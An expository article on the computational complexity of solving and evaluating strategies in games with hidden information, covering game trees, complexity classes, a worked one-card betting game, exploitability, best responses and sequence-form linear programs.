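# The computational complexity of evaluating strategies in games with hidden information

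## Games, hidden information and the complexity classes used to compare them

Computational complexity theory is the study of how the time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. For games, the usual problem is to decide whether a particular player has a strategy that wins, or wins with at least a stated probability, given the rules and a starting position. In chess, this means looking ahead through moves and replies that both players can see. A poker player has to bet without seeing the opponent's cards, even though the opponent's reply will depend on them. Hidden information, meaning facts about the state of a game that at least one player cannot see, changes how hard the problem is, by an amount that depends on who hides what from whom and how long play can last.

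### Game trees, information sets and strategies

The standard model is the extensive-form game, a tree whose root is the starting position and whose branches are legal moves. At each position where play continues, either a player chooses the next move or a random event with fixed probabilities, such as a dealer turning over a card, determines it. Each end point, or leaf, has a payoff for every player. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss.

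An information set is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart and must therefore treat alike. In chess, every information set contains a single position, which makes it a game of perfect information. In poker, an information set can contain several positions. For example, in a toy version of poker, two players each draw one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the first player then bets or checks. There are six possible deals, but the first player sees only their own card, so the six positions fall into three information sets of two.

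A strategy is a rule giving a player's move, or probabilities over moves, for everything the player might have observed. A pure strategy names one definite move for each information set, which gives the first player $2^3 = 8$ pure strategies for this opening decision. With the cards face up there would be $2^6 = 64$, so hiding the opponent's card reduces the number of strategies. The difficulty arises because the choice made with a queen has to serve against both a jack and a king, so the player cannot decide the two cases separately.

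A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random, and hidden information makes this worthwhile. Suppose one player places a coin under a cup and the other wins by naming the side that faces up. A guesser who can see the coin always wins. If the coin is hidden, a guesser who always says heads loses every time to an opponent who always places tails, but one who tosses another coin to choose wins half the time whatever the opponent does. In principle, chess players never need to randomize, because in a finite zero-sum game with perfect information some pure strategy does as well as any mixture.

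A player has perfect recall if it never forgets what it has seen or done. Such a player can randomise separately at each information set, instead of drawing a complete plan before play begins, without doing any worse. Single players are normally modelled as having perfect recall. A bridge partnership treated as one player lacks it, because that player sees one hand at one turn and a different hand at the next. This lack of recall accounts for much of the difficulty of games between teams.

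### Explicit trees and succinct games

Complexity theorists measure the resources an algorithm needs against the length of its input, so how hard a game appears depends on how it is written down. An explicit game tree lists every position. If the game has perfect information, a computer can solve it by working back from the leaves, giving each position the best result that the player to move can reach and averaging over the outcomes at chance moves. It visits each position once, so the running time grows in proportion to the length of the input.

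A succinct game is described by short rules, as chess is, or by a circuit, and its tree may be exponentially larger than that description. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, uses a general form in which a referee, a program that runs in polynomial time, relays the moves and decides who has won. Each play has a polynomial number of short moves, but a game of 100 two-way choices already has $2^{100}$ leaves, about $10^{30}$. Working back from the leaves is still correct, but a method that is fast relative to the size of the tree takes exponential time in the length of the rules. A claim that some kind of game is easy to solve therefore means little unless it specifies whether the input is the full tree or the succinct description.

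### The classes and what separates them

Six classes cover most of the games discussed here. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input and $p$ stands for any polynomial.

| Class | What a computer may use |
|---|---|
| P | Time $p(n)$ |
| NP | Time $p(n)$ to check a proposed solution; the answer is yes if some solution passes |
| PSPACE | Memory $p(n)$, with no separate limit on time |
| EXP | Time $2^{p(n)}$ |
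| NEXP | Time $2^{p(n)}$ to check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long |
| 2EXP (doubly exponential time) | Time $2^{2^{p(n)}}$ |

The growth is steep. For $n = 10$, $n^2$ is 100 and $2^n$ is 1,024, while $2^{2^n}$ has 309 digits.

Checking a given strategy is a different problem from deciding whether a good strategy exists. If a strategy fits in a short table that a computer can check quickly, the existence question is in NP. If the table is exponentially long and checking it takes time exponential in the length of the rules, the question is in NEXP.

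Each class in the table contains the one above it:

$$\mathrm{P} \subseteq \mathrm{NP} \subseteq \mathrm{PSPACE} \subseteq \mathrm{EXP} \subseteq \mathrm{NEXP} \subseteq \mathrm{2EXP}$$

Every NP problem is in PSPACE because a computer can try each candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. PSPACE lies inside EXP because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one. NEXP lies inside 2EXP because there are at most doubly exponentially many solutions of exponential length to try.

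Mathematicians have proved that, along this chain, P differs from EXP, NP from NEXP, and EXP from 2EXP. The proof for P and EXP uses the task of taking a program's text, of length $n$, running the program on that text for $2^n$ steps, and giving the opposite answer. This takes roughly exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program could do it. Adding comments to that program's text would increase $n$ until $2^n$ exceeded its running time. Given the padded text as input, the program would then have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. The proof for NP and NEXP is similar but needs more care, because a guess-and-check computation answers "no" only if every guess fails, so flipping the result of a single guess doesn't reverse the answer.

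No one has proved that any two neighbours in the chain differ. Since P differs from EXP, at least one of the three inclusions must be strict, but nobody knows which. Even whether P differs from PSPACE is unknown, and progress has been slow. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025), Ryan Williams proved that a computation taking time $t$ can run in memory of about $\sqrt{t \log t}$. It follows that some problems solvable in linear memory need nearly quadratic time. Separating P from PSPACE would require a stronger result, that some problem solvable in polynomial memory cannot be solved in polynomial time.

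No result in complexity theory from 2026 altered this list. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts settling 372 open problems, including a proof that randomness adds no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory, but that result concerns classes inside P. In *Open No More*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow (2026) judged that nothing in the release brought a resolution of P versus NP closer, and wrote that complexity theorists believe PSPACE and NEXP are different.

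The exponential-time hypothesis was refuted later that month. It conjectured that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula built from three-variable clauses, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The new algorithm runs in about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which beats every such bound but is still far from polynomial. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A related speed-up applies to guess-and-check computation in general, but it is so slight that simulating NEXP deterministically still takes doubly exponential time. Any lower bound for a game that relied on the hypothesis may still be true, but it now lacks a proof. Completeness results, which concern translations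 between problems, do not depend on the hypothesis.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result shows that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix. Such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) concludes that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. On 3 December the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still listed P versus NP as open, and did not expect to live to see a proof by a human or a machine (Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026). Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is 96% confident that P ≠ NP, but would not rule out a proof within days or within a year (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

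A jump from EXP to 2EXP is a proved increase in a game's difficulty. Nearly every specialist believes that a jump from PSPACE to NEXP is also an increase, but nobody has proved it yet.

### The formula game

The natural baseline is a game in which the players hide nothing. One example uses the formula $(y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$, which is true exactly when $y$ and $z$ differ. The statement $\forall y\, \exists z$, "for every $y$ there is a $z$ that makes the formula true", is correct, because $z can be the opposite of $y$. The statement $\exists z\, \forall y$, "there is a $z$ that works for every $y$", is false. Logicians call such statements quantified Boolean formulas, and each one defines a two-player game. The players set the variables in the order written. The existential player sets those marked $\exists$ and tries to make the formula true, while the universal player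 sets those marked $\forall$ and tries to make it false. The statement is true if and only if the existential player has a winning strategy. Swapping the order of the quantifiers changes only which player sees the other's move before choosing, much as in the coin game.

A slightly longer case shows how a computer decides such a game:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\; (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

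A depth-first search starts with $x$ and $y$ both false. The first clause then fails for both values of $z$, so setting $x$ false loses, and the search can skip the branch where $x$ is false and $y$ is true. With $x$ true and $y$ false, setting $z$ false makes the second clause false, but setting $z$ true satisfies all three clauses. With $x$ and $y$ both true, setting $z$ false satisfies all three. The existential player therefore wins by setting $x$ true and then giving $z$ the opposite value to $y$. The search visits five of the eight leaves.

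At any moment the search holds only the current values of the variables and a note of which branches remain to try. With $n$ variables the time may reach $2^n$, but the memory grows in proportion to $n$, plus room for the formula. Writing out a winning strategy can take far more space. If the players alternate, the last existential move may depend on about $n/2$ earlier universal choices, which requires a table of $2^{n/2}$ entries. The search never stores that table. Once it has solved a branch, it keeps one bit for win or lose and discards the rest. It can do this because the best play in one branch has no bearing on the best play in another, which is no longer true when information sets link the branches.

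Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), proved that such games correspond exactly to polynomial memory. They defined an alternating machine, in which each configuration belongs to either an existential or a universal player, and which accepts an input when the existential player can force acceptance. Alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE. One half of the proof is the depth-first search just described. For the other half, consider the claim that a machine with memory $S$ gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one within $c^S$ steps. The existential player names a configuration at the midpoint. The universal player picks the half it doubts, and they repeat the exchange on that half. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, so the universal player can always pick a false one. After about $S$ rounds, only a single step is left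 to check, which is easy. Each configuration takes about $S$ steps to write down, so the whole game takes about $S^2$ steps. Feigenbaum presents the same model as two powerful players arguing before a polynomial-time referee, and AI debate draws on this version.

Every problem in PSPACE thus translates efficiently into a formula game, and the formula game is itself in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete. In a 1998 survey, Feigenbaum reports that the games still capture exactly PSPACE when coin tosses replace the universal player and the question becomes whether the existential player can win with probability at least one half. At that time, no class was known to fit games of imperfect information so robustly.

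All this assumes that play has polynomial length. Pieces on a chessboard can move back and forth, so a game on a large board may last exponentially many moves, and the path from the root no longer fits in polynomial memory. But the number of positions is still at most exponential, so a computer can list them all, mark the finished ones as won or lost, and sweep through the list repeatedly. On each sweep, it marks a position as won for the player to move if some move leads to a win for that player, and as lost if every move leads to a loss. Every sweep except the last marks at least one new position, so the procedure ends in exponential time. Neither side can force a win from any position left unmarked.

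Chandra and colleagues also proved the converse, so alternating polynomial space equals EXP. The full record of an exponential-time computation is a huge table with one row for each step, but a position in their game holds only a row number, a column number and a claimed symbol. The existential player supports the claim by naming four neighbouring symbols in the previous row. The universal player challenges one of them, and play moves back one row at a time until it reaches the input, where the referee can check the claimed symbol directly.

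Demaine and Hearn's *Constraint Logic* (2008) classifies familiar games this way. Hex and Othello, in which each move fills a space, are PSPACE-complete on boards of general size. Chess, checkers and Go under Japanese rules are EXP-complete. One-player puzzles are lower, in NP if the number of moves has a polynomial bound and in PSPACE if it does not. Small rule changes can move a game between classes. According to Demaine's *Lecture 19 Scribe Notes* (2014), forbidding repeated positions moves generalised chess and checkers up to exponential memory, because a player must then consider the whole history of the game. A polynomial limit on the number of moves puts the same games in PSPACE.

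### What a completeness result covers

No polynomial-time algorithm solves every position of an EXP-complete game, whether or not P equals NP. For a PSPACE-complete game, the same conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE. Both results apply to families of boards that grow without limit. Ordinary chess has one board size and finitely many positions, so in theory a finite table could give the outcome of every position. The theorem about generalised chess does not establish how long that table would take to compute.

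Worst-case results also do not describe the positions people actually meet. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) treats NP-completeness as a reason to try other approaches, since modern tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem. Conversely, a better worst-case algorithm may not help in practice. The algorithm that refuted the exponential-time hypothesis is a large worst-case advance, but Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will beat the clause-learning method that practical solvers already use.

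Hex shows how narrow a hardness theorem can be. The first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex. This proves that a winning strategy exists without producing one. The PSPACE-completeness result for Hex covers arbitrary positions partway through a game, where no such argument is available.

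Accepting an approximate answer does not avoid the problem in general, though it may for particular games. Feigenbaum describes a translation from any PSPACE problem into a formula game against a random opponent. In the resulting game, an existential player who plays optimally wins either with certainty or with a probability that is almost exponentially small. Telling these two cases apart is therefore PSPACE-hard.

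## What it means to evaluate a strategy when responses are hidden

The search that solves the formula game labels every position as won or lost. A good move leads to a won position, and a strategy made up of good moves is a good strategy. When players hide information, we can no longer judge a strategy by its individual moves in this way. The question of how good a strategy is can then mean several things, which have different answers and take different amounts of computation to answer.

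### Four questions about a strategy

In a two-player zero-sum game, let $u(s,t)$ be player 1's expected payoff when player 1 uses strategy $s$ and player 2 uses strategy $t$. Someone evaluating $s$ might want to know:

- how $s$ does against one known opponent, which is $u(s,t)$ for a particular $t$;
- what $s$ guarantees against every opponent, which is $g(s) = \min_t u(s,t)$;
- whether any strategy guarantees at least some amount $m$, that is, whether $\max_s g(s) \ge m$;
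- how good a single move is, such as betting with a weak hand.

A best response to $s$ is a strategy for player 2 that does as well as possible against $s$, so player 1 gets only $g(s)$. If both players have perfect recall and may randomise, the highest guarantee player 1 can reach is the value of the game.

*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) studies one-player problems and likewise separates evaluating a policy (the paper's word for a strategy) from deciding whether a good enough policy exists. The problems range in complexity from logarithmic to exponential memory, depending on the type of policy and how the input describes the process.

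People often test a strategy against known opponents when they want to know its guarantee. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs, which exploit one opponent's quirks and lose to anyone who adapts. Such tests may not give a consistent ranking either, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. According to *Approximate exploitability* (2020), such cycles are not unusual in games with hidden information.

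### A one-card betting game

Two players each put 1 into a pot. Player 1 draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and looks at it privately. Player 1 may then bet 1 more or check. After a check, the players turn the card over, and player 1 wins the pot with High and loses it with Low. After a bet, player 2 can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding 1, in which case the card decides who wins, as it does after a check. So player 1 gains or loses 1 after a check, gains or loses 2 after a call, and gains 1 after a fold.

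With High, betting is never worse than checking, since it earns at least 1 and sometimes 2. The decision with Low is harder. Let $c$ be the probability that player 2 calls. Checking loses 1 for certain, while betting, which is a bluff, earns

$$-2c + (1-c) = 1 - 3c.$$

This is more than $-1$ only if $c < 2/3$. A bluff loses 0.5 on average against someone who calls half the time, which is better than checking, but it loses 1.25 against someone who calls three quarters of the time.

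Now suppose that player 1 bets every High card and a fraction $b$ of Low cards. Averaging over the two cards gives

$$u = \tfrac12(1+c) + \tfrac12\big[b(1-3c) - (1-b)\big] = b + \tfrac{c}{2}(1-3b).$$

For a fixed $b$, player 1's expected payoff is linear in $c$, so player 2 does best by either always folding or always calling. Player 1 earns $b$ if player 2 always folds and $(1-b)/2$ if player 2 always calls, and the guarantee is the smaller of the two. As $b$ increases, the first amount rises and the second falls, so the guarantee is largest at $b = 1/3$, where both amounts are $1/3$.

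Player 2 can hold player 1 to the same amount by calling 2/3 of the time. Player 1 then earns $-1$ with Low, whether betting or checking, and at most $5/3$ with High, for an average of at most $1/3$. The value of the game is therefore $1/3$. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which each strategy is a best response to the other.

| Low cards player 1 bets | Payoff if player 2 never calls | If player 2 calls 2/3 of bets | If player 2 always calls | Guarantee |
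|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Always bluffing and never bluffing each guarantee only 0, although each is the best response to some opponents. If player 2 calls 60% of bets, for example, always bluffing earns 0.4, a little more than the $1/3$ from the equilibrium strategy. But if player 1 has misjudged an opponent who always calls, always bluffing earns 0. The equilibrium strategy earns exactly $1/3$ against every opponent, so it never profits from player 2's mistakes. *StratFormer* (2026), which deals with programs that adapt to particular opponents, describes the same trade-off.

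Whether player 1 can guarantee $1/4$ depends on whether strategies may be randomised. None of player 1's four pure strategies guarantees more than 0, but with randomisation, any bluffing rate between $1/4$ and $1/2$ is enough.

### Why a move has no value of its own

Against the equilibrium opponent, betting with Low and checking with Low both earn $-1$, so these payoffs give player 1 no reason to bluff a third of the time rather than always or never. Yet player 1's guarantee depends on that fraction. If player 2 knows the bluffing rate and plays a best response to it, the value of the same bet with the same card depends on how often player 1 bluffs. A bluff earns 1 if the rate is below $1/3$, because player 2 folds, and loses 2 if the rate is above $1/3$, because player 2 calls.

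The value of a move can thus depend on how often the player makes it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) concludes from this that methods like the one used by AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, are unsound in these games, because they rely on each state having a single value.

*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) gives an even simpler case, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors. The optimal strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, all three moves earn 0 on average. A program that looks one move ahead and fills in these values cannot recover the 40-40-20 mixture, because the values are all the same. If it plays rock every time, an opponent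 who switches to paper wins a point in every round. In chess the same shortcut works, because correct values for the positions one move ahead are enough to pick a best move.

The problem also affects player 2 in the betting game. When player 1 bluffs at the equilibrium rate, one bet in four comes from a Low card, so calling and folding both lose 1 on average. A program that treats player 1's strategy as fixed could reasonably have player 2 fold every time. Player 1 could then bluff with every Low card and earn 1 per hand instead of $1/3$.

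In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (2013), Burch, Johanson and Bowling show how to recompute part of a strategy without this risk. For each thing the opponent might know on entering that part of the game, they store the payoff the opponent could expect from steering play there. They accept a new strategy only if it raises none of these payoffs, and they prove that the whole strategy's guaranteed payoff then does not fall. In the betting game, the stored payoff for betting with Low would be $-1$. Always folding would raise it to 1, so player 2 would have to reject that strategy.

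For programs that search only part of a game, a single value for each position is not enough. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) uses a function that takes a probability distribution over the hidden facts and returns a value for each thing a player might know. After a bet in the one-card game, let $q$ be the probability that the card is Low. If $q < 1/4$, player 2 folds, and the position is worth 1 to player 1 with either card. If $q > 1/4$, player 2 calls, and the position is worth 2 to player 1 with High and $-2$ with Low. If $q = 1/4$, player 2 is indifferent, and the values depend on how often player 2 calls.

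Brown and colleagues instead let the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game. They prove that allowing every pure strategy is enough to recover an equilibrium if player 1's earlier play was optimal and the search also limits what the opponent could gain by changing its own earlier play. Listing every pure strategy is rarely possible because the opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten options at each of 100 information sets give $10^{100}$ strategies. In poker, however, Brown and colleagues did well with fewer than ten strategies.

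A move has a definite payoff only when both players' full strategies are fixed. Without those strategies, there is no answer to whether a bet is good. The closest well-defined question is whether some optimal strategy includes the bet, and answering it requires solving the game.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$ to player 1, the exploitability of player 1's strategy $s$ is the amount by which its guarantee falls short:

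$$e(s) = v - g(s).$$

The exploitability of $s$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $s$ is optimal. In the betting game, always bluffing and never bluffing both have exploitability $1/3$, and bluffing half the time has exploitability $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses an equivalent definition, which compares the payoff of $s$ against its best response with the payoff of an equilibrium strategy against its own best response.

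This formula needs $v$, which may be unknown if nobody has solved the game. Researchers get around this by measuring both players' strategies together. For a pair $(s,t)$, they add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

$$\Big[\max_{s'} u(s',t) - u(s,t)\Big] + \Big[u(s,t) - \min_{t'} u(s,t')\Big] = \max_{s'} u(s',t) - g(s).$$

The total, called NashConv, equals the sum of the two players' exploitabilities because $v$ is added in one and subtracted in the other. Many papers report half of it, as an average per player. Suppose player 1 never bluffs and player 2 always folds. Player 1 could gain 1 by bluffing every time, and player 2 could gain nothing, so NashConv is 1. Player 1's exploitability is $1/3$ and player 2's is $2/3$, but the average of $1/2$ doesn't show this difference.

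Two strategies with the same exploitability can perform very differently against actual opponents, as *Approximate exploitability* notes. Against an opponent who always folds, always bluffing earns 1 and never bluffing earns 0.

### Best responses on an explicit game tree

When both strategies are fixed, finding the expected payoff is simple arithmetic. The computer multiplies the payoff at each leaf of the tree by the probabilities along the path to it, then adds the results. Simulation gives a good estimate even if the tree is too large to list. In the betting game, where payoffs lie between $-2$ and 2, the average of 10,000 simulated hands has a standard error of at most 0.02.

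Simulating a strategy against one opponent is not enough to find the payoff it guarantees, because the worst opponent is still unknown. Finding that opponent is much easier than solving the game. Once player 1's strategy is fixed, player 1's moves are random events with known probabilities, like the deal of a card, and only player 2 still has decisions to make.

The computer gives each position a weight, the product of the probabilities of all chance moves and all player 1's moves leading to it. It then works backwards from the leaves. At each of player 2's information sets, it adds up the weighted payoffs of each move over all the positions in the set and keeps the move with the highest total. The betting game has one such information set. It contains a bet with High, with weight $1/2$, and a bet with Low, with weight $b/2$. Player 2's totals are

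$$\text{call: } -2\cdot\tfrac12 + 2\cdot\tfrac b2 = b - 1, \qquad \text{fold: } -\tfrac12 - \tfrac b2 = -\tfrac{1+b}{2}.$$

Calling is better exactly when $b > 1/3$, which agrees with the earlier calculation.

A single pass through the game tree is enough to evaluate a strategy if player 2 has perfect recall. Each of player 2's later information sets then follows from one earlier observation and move, so the computer can choose the move there before going back to the earlier choice. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, give the running time as linear in the size of the tree, a result they credit to Koller and Megiddo. The same problem is NP-hard for a team whose members see different things.

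Researchers run this calculation on real game-playing programs. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries a trained neural network at every information set of a game, records the move probabilities, and computes exact best responses over the whole tree. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this method works only if the information sets fit in memory and a full traversal is feasible. For larger games, *Approximate exploitability* trains a learning program to play against the fixed strategy, which gives only an upper bound on the strategy's guarantee. If the trained opponent wins 0.2 per game on average, the guarantee is at most $-0.2$, but if it fails to win, a better opponent may still exist.

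Choosing a strategy against two known opponents can be much harder than choosing one against a single opponent. Li and colleagues prove that in explicit games with chance moves, finding the pure strategy with the highest worst-case payoff against two known opponents is NP-hard, even for a player who sees everything. In their proof, chance picks one number from a list, and player 1 accepts or rejects it. They choose the payoffs so that if the numbers player 1 would accept add up to $x$, player 1 earns $x$ on average against one opponent and $2k - x$ against the other. The smaller of these amounts reaches $k$ only when $x = k$, so finding the best strategy also determines whether some of the numbers add up to exactly $k$, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

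When the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and $k = 7$, no selection adds up to 7, and the best pure strategy guarantees only 6. Player 1 can earn an average of 7 against either opponent by tossing a coin to decide between accepting just the 6 and accepting the 3 and the 5. More generally, when both players have perfect recall, a computer can find an optimal randomised strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

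### Succinct games and strategies given as short programs

A game with short rules may have a tree too large to write down, but a computer can still find a strategy's guarantee without storing the tree. Suppose every play has at most $T$ moves, where $T$ is polynomial in the length of the rules. Suppose also that player 1's strategy is a short program that runs in polynomial time and turns player 1's observations into probabilities for the next move. A neural network qualifies if its weights count as part of the input.

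Player 2 now faces a one-player decision problem under partial observation. Let $r$ be player 2's record so far, meaning everything player 2 has observed and done. For a complete play $h$, let $w(h)$ be the product of the probabilities of the chance moves and player 1's moves in it, and let $u_2(h)$ be player 2's payoff. Define $W(r)$ as the highest total of weighted payoffs that player 2 can get from plays that continue $r$. When the record is complete,

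$$W(r) = \sum_{h \text{ consistent with } r} w(h)\,u_2(h).$$

Before that, player 2 picks a move $a$ and then receives an observation $o$:

$$W(r) = \max_a \sum_o W(r\,a\,o).$$

Adding up $W$ over player 2's possible first observations gives the payoff of a best response, and its negative is $g(s)$.

The sum over hidden facts is inside the maximum because player 2 must choose one move for all the positions that fit the record. If player 2 could see the card in the betting game, the maximum would be inside the sum. Player 2 would call against Low and fold against High, and the guarantee for a bluffing rate of $b$ would drop from the smaller of $b$ and $(1-b)/2$ to $-b/2$.

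A depth-first search can evaluate this recursion. At each level it stores the current move and observation, a running total, and the best total so far. At the bottom, it goes through the complete plays one at a time, reusing the same memory, and runs player 1's program to find each weight. If every probability is a multiple of $2^{-q}$, every weight is a multiple of $2^{-qT}$, and the totals fit in polynomially many bits. If player 2 has 20 turns, with two moves and two possible observations at each, there are $4^{20}$ complete records, about $10^{12}$, but the search stores data for only 20 levels at a time. The search takes exponential time but uses only polynomial memory, so deciding whether a strategy of this kind guarantees at least $m$ is in PSPACE.

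A much faster general method is unlikely. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, studied a controller that chooses actions while a system moves randomly between listed states and gives rewards. They proved that finding an optimal policy for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete if the controller observes the state only partially. Any such problem is also a best-response problem, because the system can play the part of the fixed strategy. A polynomial-time method for finding guarantees would therefore imply P = PSPACE.

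Their other results show why partial observation makes the problem harder. A controller that sees the full state needs only a table of the best action for each state and step, which can be computed in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. A controller that sees nothing follows a fixed list of actions, and finding the best list is NP-complete. With partial observations, the best action may depend on the entire record of observations, and the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of steps.

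For succinct games, however, hiding facts from the best responder does not raise the complexity class. The formula game against coin tosses, which Feigenbaum describes, is already PSPACE-complete even though its single player sees everything. With partial observation, the recursion has more sums but still needs only polynomial memory.

Finding the exact payoff of a short strategy against a known opponent is probably easier than finding the payoff it guarantees against any opponent. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the corresponding one-player problem in PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that covers questions such as whether more than half of a program's random runs end in "yes".

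### Strategies with no short description

Most strategies in a succinct game have no short program. Suppose a player observes 20 bits and then makes one two-way choice. The player has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ information sets and therefore $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ pure strategies. Fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ programs are shorter than a million bits, so they account for less than one strategy in $2^{48{,}576}$. Many of the other strategies are useless for winning, but no general rule ensures that at least one good strategy has a short program.

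If all information is public, a short program for optimal play exists, although it may be slow. In the formula game, the player can run the depth-first search before each turn and make a winning move if there is one. A best responder can likewise use the recursion for $W$ to choose each action. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis give reason to think that, even with unlimited computation in advance, optimal play is not possible in general for a player who can store only a polynomial amount of information and must choose each action in polynomial time. A strategy's guarantee holds against all opponents, however slow, so the strategy may earn more than its guarantee against opponents with limited time.

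A player who hides information may be unable to plan one branch at a time, because the right choice in one situation depends on the player's choices in others. For example, whether player 1 should bet with Low depends on how often player 1 also bets with High. The player may need to make exponentially many choices together, and the only available description of the resulting strategy may be a full table of those choices.

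Someone who has such a table can check it by building the whole tree and making one backward pass. This takes time polynomial in the size of the table but exponential in the size of the rules. Polynomial working memory is still enough if the computer can look up entries without storing the table, since the recursion needs player 1's probabilities at only one information set at a time.

The length of a strategy's description matters most when deciding whether a good strategy exists. If only fast programs up to some polynomial length count, a computer can try each one in turn, check its guarantee and reuse the memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is in NEXP when every pure strategy counts, because a computer can guess the strategy's full table and check it in exponential time. Their proof allows player 1 to be a team, as long as the opponent has perfect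 recall and can therefore find a best response in a single pass.

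## Two opponents who hide information from each other

Finding a best response to a short, fixed strategy takes polynomial memory, whether or not the responder can see everything. The difficulty of deciding whether a good strategy exists depends much more on what the players can see. *Blindfold Games are Harder than Games with Perfect Information* (Jones, 1977) gives an early example, a game played on a graph with one token. Deciding whether a winning strategy exists takes polynomial time if the players can see the token, but requires polynomial space if they can't. Jones calls the blindfold version only "(probably)" much more difficult, because nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE.

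A corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, shows where the extra work comes from. An opponent puts a token in one of the cells, and a player moves it left or right, trying to stop it on cell 3. A token pushed against an end wall stays where it is. A player who can see the token needs at most two moves. A player who sees nothing can still guarantee a win by moving it right three times and then left once. The set of cells where the token might be shrinks from {1, 2, 3, 4} to {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4} and then {4}, and the move left changes it to {3}.

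The blind player in effect moves through sets of cells. With $m$ cells there are $2^m - 1$ non-empty sets, so a winning list of orders might be exponentially long. But a computer can guess the orders one at a time without storing the list. It only needs to keep the current set, which takes $m$ bits, and a counter that ends the search after $2^m$ steps. Any problem that can be solved in polynomial memory with guessing can also be solved in polynomial memory without it, so this problem is in PSPACE.

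### Solving an explicit tree with a linear program

Hidden information adds little difficulty if the input is the full game tree and both players have perfect recall. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that an optimal randomised strategy for such a game can be found in polynomial time, a result that Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen restate in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel later gave a more practical algorithm, which represents strategies in a format called the sequence form.

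One way to represent a strategy is to assign a probability to every pure strategy (a mixed strategy), but there may be exponentially many pure strategies. Another is to assign separate probabilities at each information set. This requires few probabilities, but the expected payoff is not linear in them, because the probabilities of a player's successive moves multiply. For example, if a player bets with probability $p$ and, after a raise, bets again with probability $q$, the payoff at the end of that line of play is weighted by $pq$.

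The sequence form assigns a variable, called a weight, to each sequence of a player's own moves. Here the weights would be $x_1 = p$ for the first bet and $x_2 = pq$ for both bets, and the computer can recover $q$ as $x_2/x_1$. At each information set, the weights of the sequences ending in one of the available moves must add up to the weight of the sequence leading there. The sequence form requires perfect recall, which guarantees that all positions in an information set share the same history of the player's own moves. A player with 100 information sets and ten moves at each has $10^{100}$ pure strategies but at most 1,001 sequences, counting the empty one.

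In the one-card betting game, let $x_H$ and $x_L$ be the weights of betting with High and with Low. Let $v$ be the part of player 1's expected payoff that comes from hands in which player 1 bets. The linear program is

$$\text{maximise } v + \tfrac12(x_L - x_H) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \le x_H - x_L,\qquad v \le \tfrac12(x_H + x_L),$$

with both weights between 0 and 1. The term $\tfrac12(x_L - x_H)$ is the contribution of the hands in which player 1 checks. The two inequalities cover player 2's options of calling and folding, and together they hold $v$ to what player 1 gets after player 2's better reply. The solution is $x_H = 1$, $x_L = 1/3$ and $v = 2/3$, which gives the familiar value of $1/3$.

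A larger game has one such $v$ for each of player 2's information sets, and one inequality for each move there. The right-hand side is the sum of the weighted payoffs of plays that end before player 2 moves again and the $v$'s of the information sets where player 2 might move next. The inequalities carry out the backward pass that finds a best response, while player 1's strategy remains variable. The linear program's size is linear in the size of the tree, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. If a player can forget, the problem becomes NP-hard.

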